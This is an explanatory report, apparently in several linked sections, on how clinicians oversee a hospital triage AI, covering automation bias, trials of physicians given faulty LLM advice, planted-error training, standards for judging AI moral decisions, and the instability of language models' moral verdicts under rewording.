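Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking carefully. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when a clinician sends a heart attack patient to the waiting room because the agent rated the case "can wait". It also causes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clinician overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because no warning appeared. Experiments that always show participants a recommendation, such as the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026),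 can measure only errors of commission.

In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

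Automation bias may still be weaker among experts than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Workers who earn money by finishing quickly have little reason to check a recommendation carefully.

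The rarer an agent's failures are, the harder they are to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people check a highly reliable system less as its failure rate drops. This is partly a sensible use of time. If a full check takes three minutes, a clinician who checks every label will find an error about every 30 minutes when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, but only about every 50 hours when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

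Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that organisations may have to spend more to motivate human overseers to stay alert as AI becomes more reliable (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one of the studies, they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained a target. Combining several people's judgments made this worse. If three people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, a majority vote misses it about 57% of the time. A hospital that responds to missed errors by adding reviewers and taking a majority vote could therefore miss more of them.

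A better agent can still leave fewer errors overall. The agent with a 2% error rate did so in the earlier example, even though the clinician caught only 6 of its 20 errors. But a hospital that assumed the clinician still caught 60% of them would expect 8 errors to get through instead of the actual 14.

People often don't notice that their checking has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, because their generic checks couldn't reveal them. A clinician who rereads an agent's summary without opening the original record is making the same kind of check.

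### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

A clinician who isn't sure about a patient can order another test or ask a senior colleague, but only after recognising that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, that tested whether access to AI changes how often people admit that they don't know.

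All participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model was wrong almost every time.

The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

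| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 812 in total | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 843 in total | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically, no money | 853 in total | 35% | 1% |
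| 4: AI answers shown automatically, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, participants with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right alone. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 29.6 for those without AI.

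Giving participants in the second experiment the chance to win or lose money helped somewhat. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, but they still almost never declined to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show how people behave with an agent that rarely fails, because the AI was nearly always wrong. People might give up "I don't know" even more readily with a reliable agent, but they would usually be right to do so. The stakes were also tiny, and clinicians have professional reasons to admit doubt that people answering film questions don't have. The fourth experiment's result is the most worrying for a hospital, because many clinical systems show their recommendations unasked, as the AI did in that experiment.

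### Physicians with faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians saw correct recommendations for all six patients. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

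The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Veeva), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI.

Three assessors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

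The 14-point drop is an average over all six patients, but only three had faulty recommendations. If the other three recommendations helped both groups equally, the drop on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

The trial can prove only that bad information leads to bad decisions, because no group received the same errors from a source other than the AI. Physicians who read those errors in a textbook, or heard them from a respected colleague, might have done just as badly. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that people may follow an algorithm more readily than a person, but their participants were laypeople. A trial that attributed the same faulty advice to an AI for some physicians and to a consultant for others would directly test whether the source matters.

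The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians who saw errors did worse than they would have done alone. They received three bad recommendations in place of three good ones, and the 14-point gap combines the effect of the bad ones with the loss of the good ones. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), provides better evidence of harm: systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

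The reply matters to a hospital mainly when the hospital is choosing a remedy. If physicians follow any confident source, the hospital needs to teach them to question all their sources. If they are especially likely to follow AI, changing how the agent presents its advice might help. In either case, physicians with 20 hours of training failed to correct many errors they should have been able to recognise, so the hospital can't assume that its own clinicians will catch such errors.

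### Confidence displays

Showing how likely an agent is to be right could help clinicians decide where to look more closely. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

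This is good evidence that a warning about a specific case can help, although the wide interval leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A larger concern is that the researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, several language models may miss the same error, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

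An agent's stated confidence may be of little help in deciding whether to trust it over a human. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, when the humans and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance. One agent reported 90% confidence that a question about Christ was about Willy Wonka. A hospital should test any display of an agent's confidence on cases where its clinicians and the agent disagree, because those are the cases where the display could change a decision.

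A display can also make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a screen that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

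If clinicians record their own label before they see the agent's, they have to examine the patient without knowing the agent's answer. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this kind of design reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without it. Clinicians who dislike the extra step may enter a careless first answer just to see the agent's label.

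A first answer can also be hard to give up. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study always answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and they missed correct suggestions more often than they were misled by wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that saw the suggestions first, so it doesn't show that answering first caused this pattern. But answering first could plausibly raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance, which would do more harm than good if the AI is usually right when it and the person disagree.

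Clinical evidence doesn't yet clearly favour having either the AI or the physician give the first opinion. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians made better diagnoses with the AI in either order than with conventional resources alone. Neither order clearly beat the AI working alone.

Recording a first answer also gives the hospital the data for both ratios. The hospital could ask for a first answer on a random 5% of patients, which would take little time, and require one for every patient only if the ratios show that clinicians are giving up too many right answers.

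### Training with planted errors

Lectures about automation bias seem to do little, given Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review and the physicians' 20-hour course. Practice on real mistakes might do more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers regularly encounter planted errors, because the experts in the 2010 review lost vigilance when automation was reliably right and regained it when its reliability varied. That evidence supports the idea only indirectly. A direct test would have some clinicians practise on planted errors and others not, then count how many of the agent's real errors each group caught months later.

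Planted errors are already useful for measuring how well people check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, so a hospital should record its clinicians' final decisions as well as whether they express doubt.

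Suppose the triage agent mislabels 10 of 1,000 patients and the hospital plants another 40 wrong labels. Clinicians then see an error in about 1 in 20 patients instead of 1 in 100. If they did no better than the EduPanel experts, they would accept about 22 of the 40 planted labels, and the software would have to correct each of those before anyone acted on it. They would also question about 95 of the 950 correct labels, which takes time and could lead to new mistakes. Running the exercise on past cases would avoid the danger to patients, but clinicians would know they were being tested.

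Clinicians also need to stay good enough at the task to recognise an error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a 2025 colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rates without AI fell after their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection. Airline pilots face a similar problem. The Straits Times notes that they learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. A triage clinician could likewise work some shifts without the agent.

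The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones. The EduPanel experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. A hospital that planted only glaring mistakes, such as labeling a patient who has stopped breathing "can wait", would greatly overestimate how watchful its clinicians are.

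## Reliability when there is no agreed right answer

Error rates, reliance ratios and planted errors all require an agreed right answer. A moral decision, such as which of two urgent patients gets the only free bed, may not have one. Matt Turek, who managed a DARPA programme on such decisions, made the same point about conventional tests of AI when the agency announced the programme (DARPA, 2022).

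Some choices are unacceptable even when there is no agreed right answer. Everyone would consider an agent unreliable if it gave a hospital bed to whichever patient had the shorter surname. The hospital still needs a definition of failure, but one that doesn't depend on a known right answer.

### Four standards and one dilemma

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case in which a car hits a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and a medic must decide whom to treat first. A language model with no further instructions chose the thief because of the injuries. When the researchers set the same model to give weight to what patients deserve, it chose the other person. Either choice could be a failure, depending on the standard used to judge it.

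| Standard | The agent fails if it... | Acceptable choice in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | departs from what most experts would do | Whoever most of the consulted medics would treat first |
| Compliance with a rule | breaks a rule fixed in advance | The thief, if the rule is "worst injuries first" |
| Consistency | decides morally equivalent cases differently | Either, if it chooses the same way in every equivalent case |
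| Fidelity to a person | departs from how a particular person decides | Whoever the medic in charge would treat first |

Suppose seven of ten medics would treat a thief before another patient. If decisions are scored by agreement with the majority of experts, an agent that treats the other patient first is wrong, but so are three experienced medics. If the panel splits 7–3 on every case in a test, an agent that always sides with the majority scores 100%, while the average medic on the panel scores 70%. The agent is more typical than the medics, not a better judge, and a panel from another hospital might split 4–6, making the other choice correct. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, also object that scoring decisions by expert judgment can introduce bias and miss the diversity of human reasoning. The standard works best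 when the experts are nearly unanimous. A hospital could still use a panel to find out which of its decisions are contested.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that if developers build an agent on a stated moral framework, assessors can compare its outputs with what the framework implies, which varies less than individual opinions. For example, if a thief is more badly hurt than another patient, any inspector can see that the rule "worst injuries first" requires the agent to treat the thief. But someone has to choose the rule, and it won't settle a case in which both patients are equally hurt. It can also give a bad answer in a case its writers didn't foresee, such as when the thief will almost certainly die whatever the medic does and the other patient will die without prompt help. Medics disagree about when to make exceptions, so some of the original disagreement remains.

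Consistency can be tested without knowing the right answer. If the agent treats the thief first, it should do so again when the notes describe the two patients in the opposite order. But someone has to decide which cases are equivalent. If the car had hit two shoppers with the same injuries, a medic who thinks blame is irrelevant would expect the same decision, but a medic who thinks blame matters would not. A consistent agent can also make bad decisions. It would pass the test if it always treated the less injured patient first, or if it labeled every patient "can wait".

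Fidelity allows both choices to be right, each for a different medic. This makes sense if the agent stands in for someone who was entitled to make the decision. The drawback is that a patient's place in the queue depends on whose judgment the agent copies. It already depends on who is on duty, but an agent could apply one medic's preferences to thousands of patients. An agent may also match a person's decisions but not their reasons. The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates the two by giving each participant advisers that match their decisions, their reasons or both. If a medic treats the thief first because the thief is worse injured, and the agent does so because the thief is younger, they will disagree when the worse-injured patient is the older one.

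### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, which compares the agent with people in general. A judge reads a human's and a machine's answers to moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. A machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so they added a comparative version. In that version, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

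Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave GPT-4 modified forms of two moral Turing tests. Their 286 American participants compared ten pairs of short passages, one by a philosophy student and one by GPT-4, about why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. Before they knew that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once they knew, they identified the computer's passages more often than chance. GPT-4 thus passed the comparative test, which requires answers at least as good as a human's, but failed the original, which requires answers that people can't tell from a human's. It may have failed because its answers were noticeably better. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants often struggled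 to tell AI justifications from human ones, and they favoured the AI's judgments more strongly in complex scenarios.

These results concern how convincing readers find a moral argument. Most people already agree that armed robbery is wrong, so an agent's good paragraph about it is weak evidence of how the agent would choose between two patients.

Memorisation is a more basic problem. The test treats two systems as morally equal if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so Vijayaraghavan and Badea point out that a machine could pass by memorising a large and varied enough set of human answers. They are willing to count memorisation as a kind of learning, but they don't think it justifies trust, because nothing guarantees that the machine will handle a case outside the set.

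The objection applies to impressive-looking results. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. The paper describes how to test such a match by changing a few words so that the meaning changes but most of the text stays the same. People should then change their ratings, while a model that relies on familiar wording may not. A reliable agent has to respond to differences that matter as well as ignore those that don't. A hospital could test for the first of these in the thief case by changing the thief's "crushed chest" to a "bruised chest" and checking that an agent meant to decide by injuries changes its choice.

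### Measuring how a medic decides

DARPA's In the Moment programme uses fidelity to a particular person as its standard. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the agents, and CACI runs the evaluation (DARPA, 2023), so the companies building the agents don't evaluate their own work.

What the teams measure are decision-maker attributes, tendencies in how someone decides that can lead equally competent people to different choices. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six of them: following protocol, treating everyone equally, avoiding risk, staying with current patients, rewarding moral merit and maximising the overall benefit. A more recent study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical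 Decision Making*, used these four:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much weight someone gives to patients' moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How much someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit |
| Personal safety | How much someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How readily someone looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

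The process starts with probes, which are hard choices between competing considerations, such as blame and injury in the thief case. Cohn and colleagues turned a medic's answers into a probability distribution, because a medic who usually ignores blame may still make exceptions, and an average would hide them. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario. That was too many to be practical, so they used fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

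Engineers then give the agent a target to match, such as the medic's own profile. Hu and colleagues did this with a written prompt that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low in it behaves. Ravichandran and colleagues tested four language models with prompts of this kind. The models chose the option that fitted the target 66–75% of the time, compared with about 50% without the prompts. Those models are now old, but the results show that setting a target doesn't ensure that an agent meets it.

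Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for merit focus and treating the other person first at 0.9. For a medic whose target is 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the agent treats the other person first. For a medic whose target is 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so it treats the thief first.

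The next step is to score the match. Cohn and colleagues compare the medic's distribution, P, with the agent's, Q, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic favours the more deserving patient in 80% of choices. An agent that does so in 70% of choices has a divergence of 0.01 from the medic, while one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

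A good score doesn't guarantee agreement about individual patients, because the measure compares overall patterns. If the medic and the agent each favour the more deserving patient in eight of ten cases, but their two exceptions are in different cases, their divergence is 0 even though they disagree in four of the ten cases.

Finally, the medic reviews the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers, rates how much they trust each one, and indicates which they would delegate to. In Cohn and colleagues' studies, participants saw no explanations or scores and weren't told whether a decision-maker was a human or an AI, so their ratings couldn't reflect a general liking or dislike of AI.

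### What the medics chose

Early results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between the match and trust among 32 medics, nurses, paramedics and emergency physicians. A later study found a link for the tendency to save as many lives as possible, but not for the tendency to favour patients likely to recover a good quality of life. When the team recalculated the scores with a new method, the link appeared for both tendencies. Revising the scoring after a disappointing result can produce a link by chance, so new participants were needed to check whether this one was real.

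McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. Each participant judged decisions from agents whose targets were close to or far from the participant's own attributes, and from a baseline agent with no target. Participants tended to trust an agent more when the match was closer (the correlation was 0.22 for a single attribute and 0.23 for several). When they had to choose between the aligned agent and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned agent 85% of the time, which equals the goal for the programme's second phase. Kitware says DARPA raised that goal from 60%.

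A correlation of 0.22 means that the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, so a close match is a poor guide to whether a particular medic will trust an agent. The 85% figure looks much stronger partly because medics had to choose between two agents. Ratings vary for many reasons, including how generous each medic is with high marks, but in a forced choice even a slight preference counts in full. Medics also had to pick an agent even if they wouldn't delegate to either, so the result doesn't mean that they would delegate 85% of their decisions.

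McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This suggests that the probes measure more than how people answer questionnaires. The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, used the programme's methods with British medics in October 2025, but its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

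### Whether the delegation was warranted

A medic's willingness to delegate to an agent doesn't show that delegating would be wise. A medic with poor priorities will probably prefer an agent that shares them, and the closer the match, the stronger the preference. Cohn and colleagues still measure trustworthiness by how closely the agent's priorities match the medic's, and Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) calls trust the central metric. If trustworthiness means doing the job dependably, as in the previous section, trust can't be the test of it. The patients were simulated, so no later outcome could show whether the medics had delegated to the right agent. Independent reviewers could at least have marked the decisions that no competent medic would defend.

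This gap matters more as supervision decreases. Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". When nobody reviews an agent's decisions, showing that it is reliable requires better evidence than the approval of the person who delegated them.

An agent that faithfully reproduces a person's decisions also reproduces their biases. Suppose a medic strongly favours members of their own unit. An agent set to match that medic's affiliation focus will treat a comrade with a broken arm before a stranger with a worse injury, and it will score very well on fidelity. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment, so matching this medic more closely would make the agent more likely to break the law.

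The programme's defenders could reply that the medic already had this bias and that measuring it makes it visible. That is an advantage, because the engineers can then choose a different target. A hospital could set affiliation focus to zero for everyone and let the agent follow each clinician only where the hospital's rules leave a choice. This seems better than pure fidelity, but someone would have to decide which preferences are legitimate, and people will disagree about that too.

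The case for an agent copying a person faithfully is strongest when that person will live with the consequences. McVay and colleagues suggest, for example, an agent that brings a patient's lifestyle and priorities into decisions about their treatment. A patient may refuse an operation for reasons nobody else shares, but a medic choosing between two strangers has no comparable right to follow personal taste.

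### Moral judgments under rewording

Whichever standard a hospital adopts, an agent that changes its moral judgment when someone rephrases a note will sometimes fail it.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers then changed how they told each story or asked the question.

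| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A cue about blame, such as friends' opinions | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the model's standing instructions | 22.5% |

The small edits made little difference, since the models contradicted themselves about as often when the text stayed the same. Cues about blame are harder to interpret, because what a narrator's friends think might be relevant evidence. The other changes are more troubling. Retelling a story in the third person changed more than a quarter of the verdicts, even though two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

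In one story, a man described questioning his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which changed his attitude but not what he had done.

Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time when the researchers altered the story, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. The models were least stable on the most ambiguous disputes, which have no agreed right answer and where consistency matters most. Because the instructions also affected the verdicts, a hospital that changes its agent to explain itself before recommending a patient may also change which patient the agent recommends.

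Newer models seem more consistent, although the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of ten reworded dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the rewordings did not test the changes of viewpoint that had caused the most trouble in the Reddit disputes.

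Madur also varied the people in ten other dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed depending on who was involved in three of the dilemmas without extended reasoning, and in only one with it. Some variations concerned race or religion, which should make no difference to a triage agent, so a changed verdict is a failure. Others concerned age or criminal history. Some people consider these relevant, so a changed verdict may reflect a moral view. A hospital therefore has to decide which cases it considers equivalent before it counts inconsistencies.

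All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, but it was bound to be low because Madur had grouped those scenarios by the models' disagreement. The number of disputed scenarios is more useful than the agreement rate within them. If a hospital switched to another company's model, the new agent might resolve some of the hospital's dilemmas differently, even if both agents were perfectly consistent.

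Training can improve one kind of consistency and leave another almost unchanged. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral argument cut the share of ambiguous dilemmas in which reordering the options changed its answer from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the model was given each side's account of a dispute in turn, it sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced these rates to 2.1% and 26.8%. A triage agent could pass every test of reordered options and still favour whichever patient's relative wrote the account.

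### What inconsistent advice does to people

The available experiments suggest that people's own judgments often take on these inconsistencies, so a clinician who reviews the agent's recommendation may not filter them out. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in several different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its advice was sometimes for and sometimes against.

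They then showed one of these answers to each participant before asking about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version, the participant could switch it to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge. The analysis covers the 767 people who correctly remembered what the advice was and who had given it. Their judgments moved towards the advice in both dilemmas, and by almost the same amount whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

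That exclusion removed 59% of the original participants, and the people who remember advice best may also be those it affects most. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included one in Japan, where 1,814 people received advice on one of four tasks and 111 others received none. The advice changed judgments about switching the track but did not significantly change judgments about pushing the stranger. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. The group without advice answered in a separate, earlier survey, so other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

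A clinician choosing between two patients has training and responsibilities that these participants lacked, and may resist influence better. But the choice is probably more like switching the track than pushing someone off a bridge, since it usually involves weighing one person's prospects against another's at some distance. If the agent's recommendation depends on how a nurse worded the notes, the clinician's decision may come to depend on that wording too, and the clinician may sincerely describe the decision as their own judgment.

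A hospital can test whether an agent makes its clinicians' decisions less consistent, even when nobody can say which patient should get a bed. It could write two versions of the same dilemma that its clinicians agree are morally equivalent, and randomly assign each clinician one version, with or without the agent's advice. If the wording affects final decisions more among clinicians who see the advice, the agent is making the team less consistent. The hospital can't detect this by asking clinicians whether the agent influenced them.

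## Does reliable collaboration require interpretability?

A hospital can test whether its triage agent contradicts itself, breaks a rule or makes clinicians less consistent without knowing how the agent reaches its recommendations. Researchers disagree about whether such tests are enough for moral decisions. Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue, in a single sentence, that people also need interpretability. They assume that every decision requiring moral consideration is potentially high-stakes and "enabled by reliable human-agent collaboration", and infer that it needs some form of interpretability. They count an agent as interpretable if people can follow its workings directly, or if it is an opaque "black box" that comes with explanations produced afterwards. Their opponents hold that a well-tested agent deserves belief even if nobody understands it.

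### An argument with two missing premises

Many papers treat the need for interpretability as an axiom, as Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Vijayaraghavan and Badea do give a reason, but their conclusion follows only with four premises:

1. Morally loaded decisions are potentially high-stakes.
2. Making them well depends on reliable collaboration between a person and an agent.
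3. The collaboration is reliable only if the person can notice and correct the agent's errors.
4. Noticing and correcting those errors requires some grasp of how the agent decides.

The paper states only the first two. The other two are a reconstruction, but they fit its description of interpretability as a debugging tool for correcting and preventing errors. Without them, a team might be reliable because its agent rarely errs, even if nobody understood how the agent works.

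The first premise depends heavily on the word "potentially", since some moral decisions, like the one about the holiday appointment, have low stakes. Vijayaraghavan and Badea defend it better with the example of an agent that sorts the news to show its maker more cheerful stories. This agent does little harm while one person uses it, but if a company sells it to the public, its small choices could add up to echo chambers. The example supports caution about widely used agents, but gives little reason for caution about one that schedules a single department's appointments. Decisions about kidneys and intensive care beds satisfy the premise without this argument.

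For the second premise, they cite three works, none of which shows that people and agents make better moral decisions together. One is an engineering paper on control protocols for autonomous systems with a human in the loop. Another is a survey of 958 people, who worried about automated decisions in general but often rated specific AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. If anything, this suggests that the public might accept some decisions made by AI alone. The third is Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion, which shows that people can fail to use a good agent, but it involved no moral decisions.

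Vijayaraghavan and Badea give a better reason elsewhere in the paper. Real decisions have several stages, and they doubt that AI will ever take over all of them, so they want it to help at the stages where people tend to err or have too much data to absorb. This supports the more modest premise that if a hospital uses an agent for part of a moral decision, the result depends on both the agent and the person. The hospital could still allocate its last bed by lottery, without an agent, but the modest premise is enough for the argument because the question is what teams require.

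### Who has to catch the errors?

A clinician usually can't tell that a laboratory machine has misread a blood sample. The laboratory finds such faults by running samples whose values it knows, so the clinician can rely on the machine without correcting it. Similarly, pharmacy software can block any dose above a set maximum, whatever led an agent to suggest it. A person's corrections can even do harm if the agent is very accurate, as with the earlier agent that erred in only 2% of cases.

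The third premise is therefore too strong. Reliable collaboration requires some person or procedure to catch the agent's errors, but it doesn't have to be the person in the team. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a case in which no person or procedure did. Software faults caused Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained to interpret them, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a catastrophe.

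Procedures work best when somebody eventually learns the right answer, as the hospital usually does after a missed heart attack. When the agent chooses which of two patients gets the only free bed, the hospital has no equivalent of the laboratory's known samples to check the choice against, so the agent can't build up a record of correct choices.

The hospital can still check for broken rules and inconsistent decisions. Those checks could miss an agent that favours patients whose relatives write long, articulate notes, because it could follow every written rule and decide the same way every time. Anyone who suspected the problem could rewrite the notes and see whether the recommendation changed, without knowing how the agent works. But someone has to suspect it first, and knowing what influences the agent's recommendations is one way to identify what to test.

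The agent's autonomy also affects how much depends on the clinician. In a 2025 review of the medical literature on this question, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. A clinician who receives a recommendation can at least compare it with what they observe in the patient.

### Knowing that something works without knowing how

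The best-known objection to the fourth premise comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. They had good evidence that these drugs helped, which mattered more to patients than the mechanism. A convincing theory can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

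Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that some critics call preferring interpretable systems to more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". On this view, a hospital that chooses an understandable agent over a more accurate one will miss more heart attacks so that its clinicians can feel better informed. Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. An accurate agent saves no lives if nobody uses it, but this shows only that interpretability can help with adoption. The argument would be much weaker if clinicians were equally willing to use a well-tested black box after a month's trial.

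People often can't explain their own expertise either. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) borrow the philosopher Feldman's example of an expert and a novice who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified because it comes from a process that usually identifies birds correctly, even though the expert can't describe that process in detail. This account of justification is called reliabilism, and Ferrario and colleagues apply it to whole human–AI teams.

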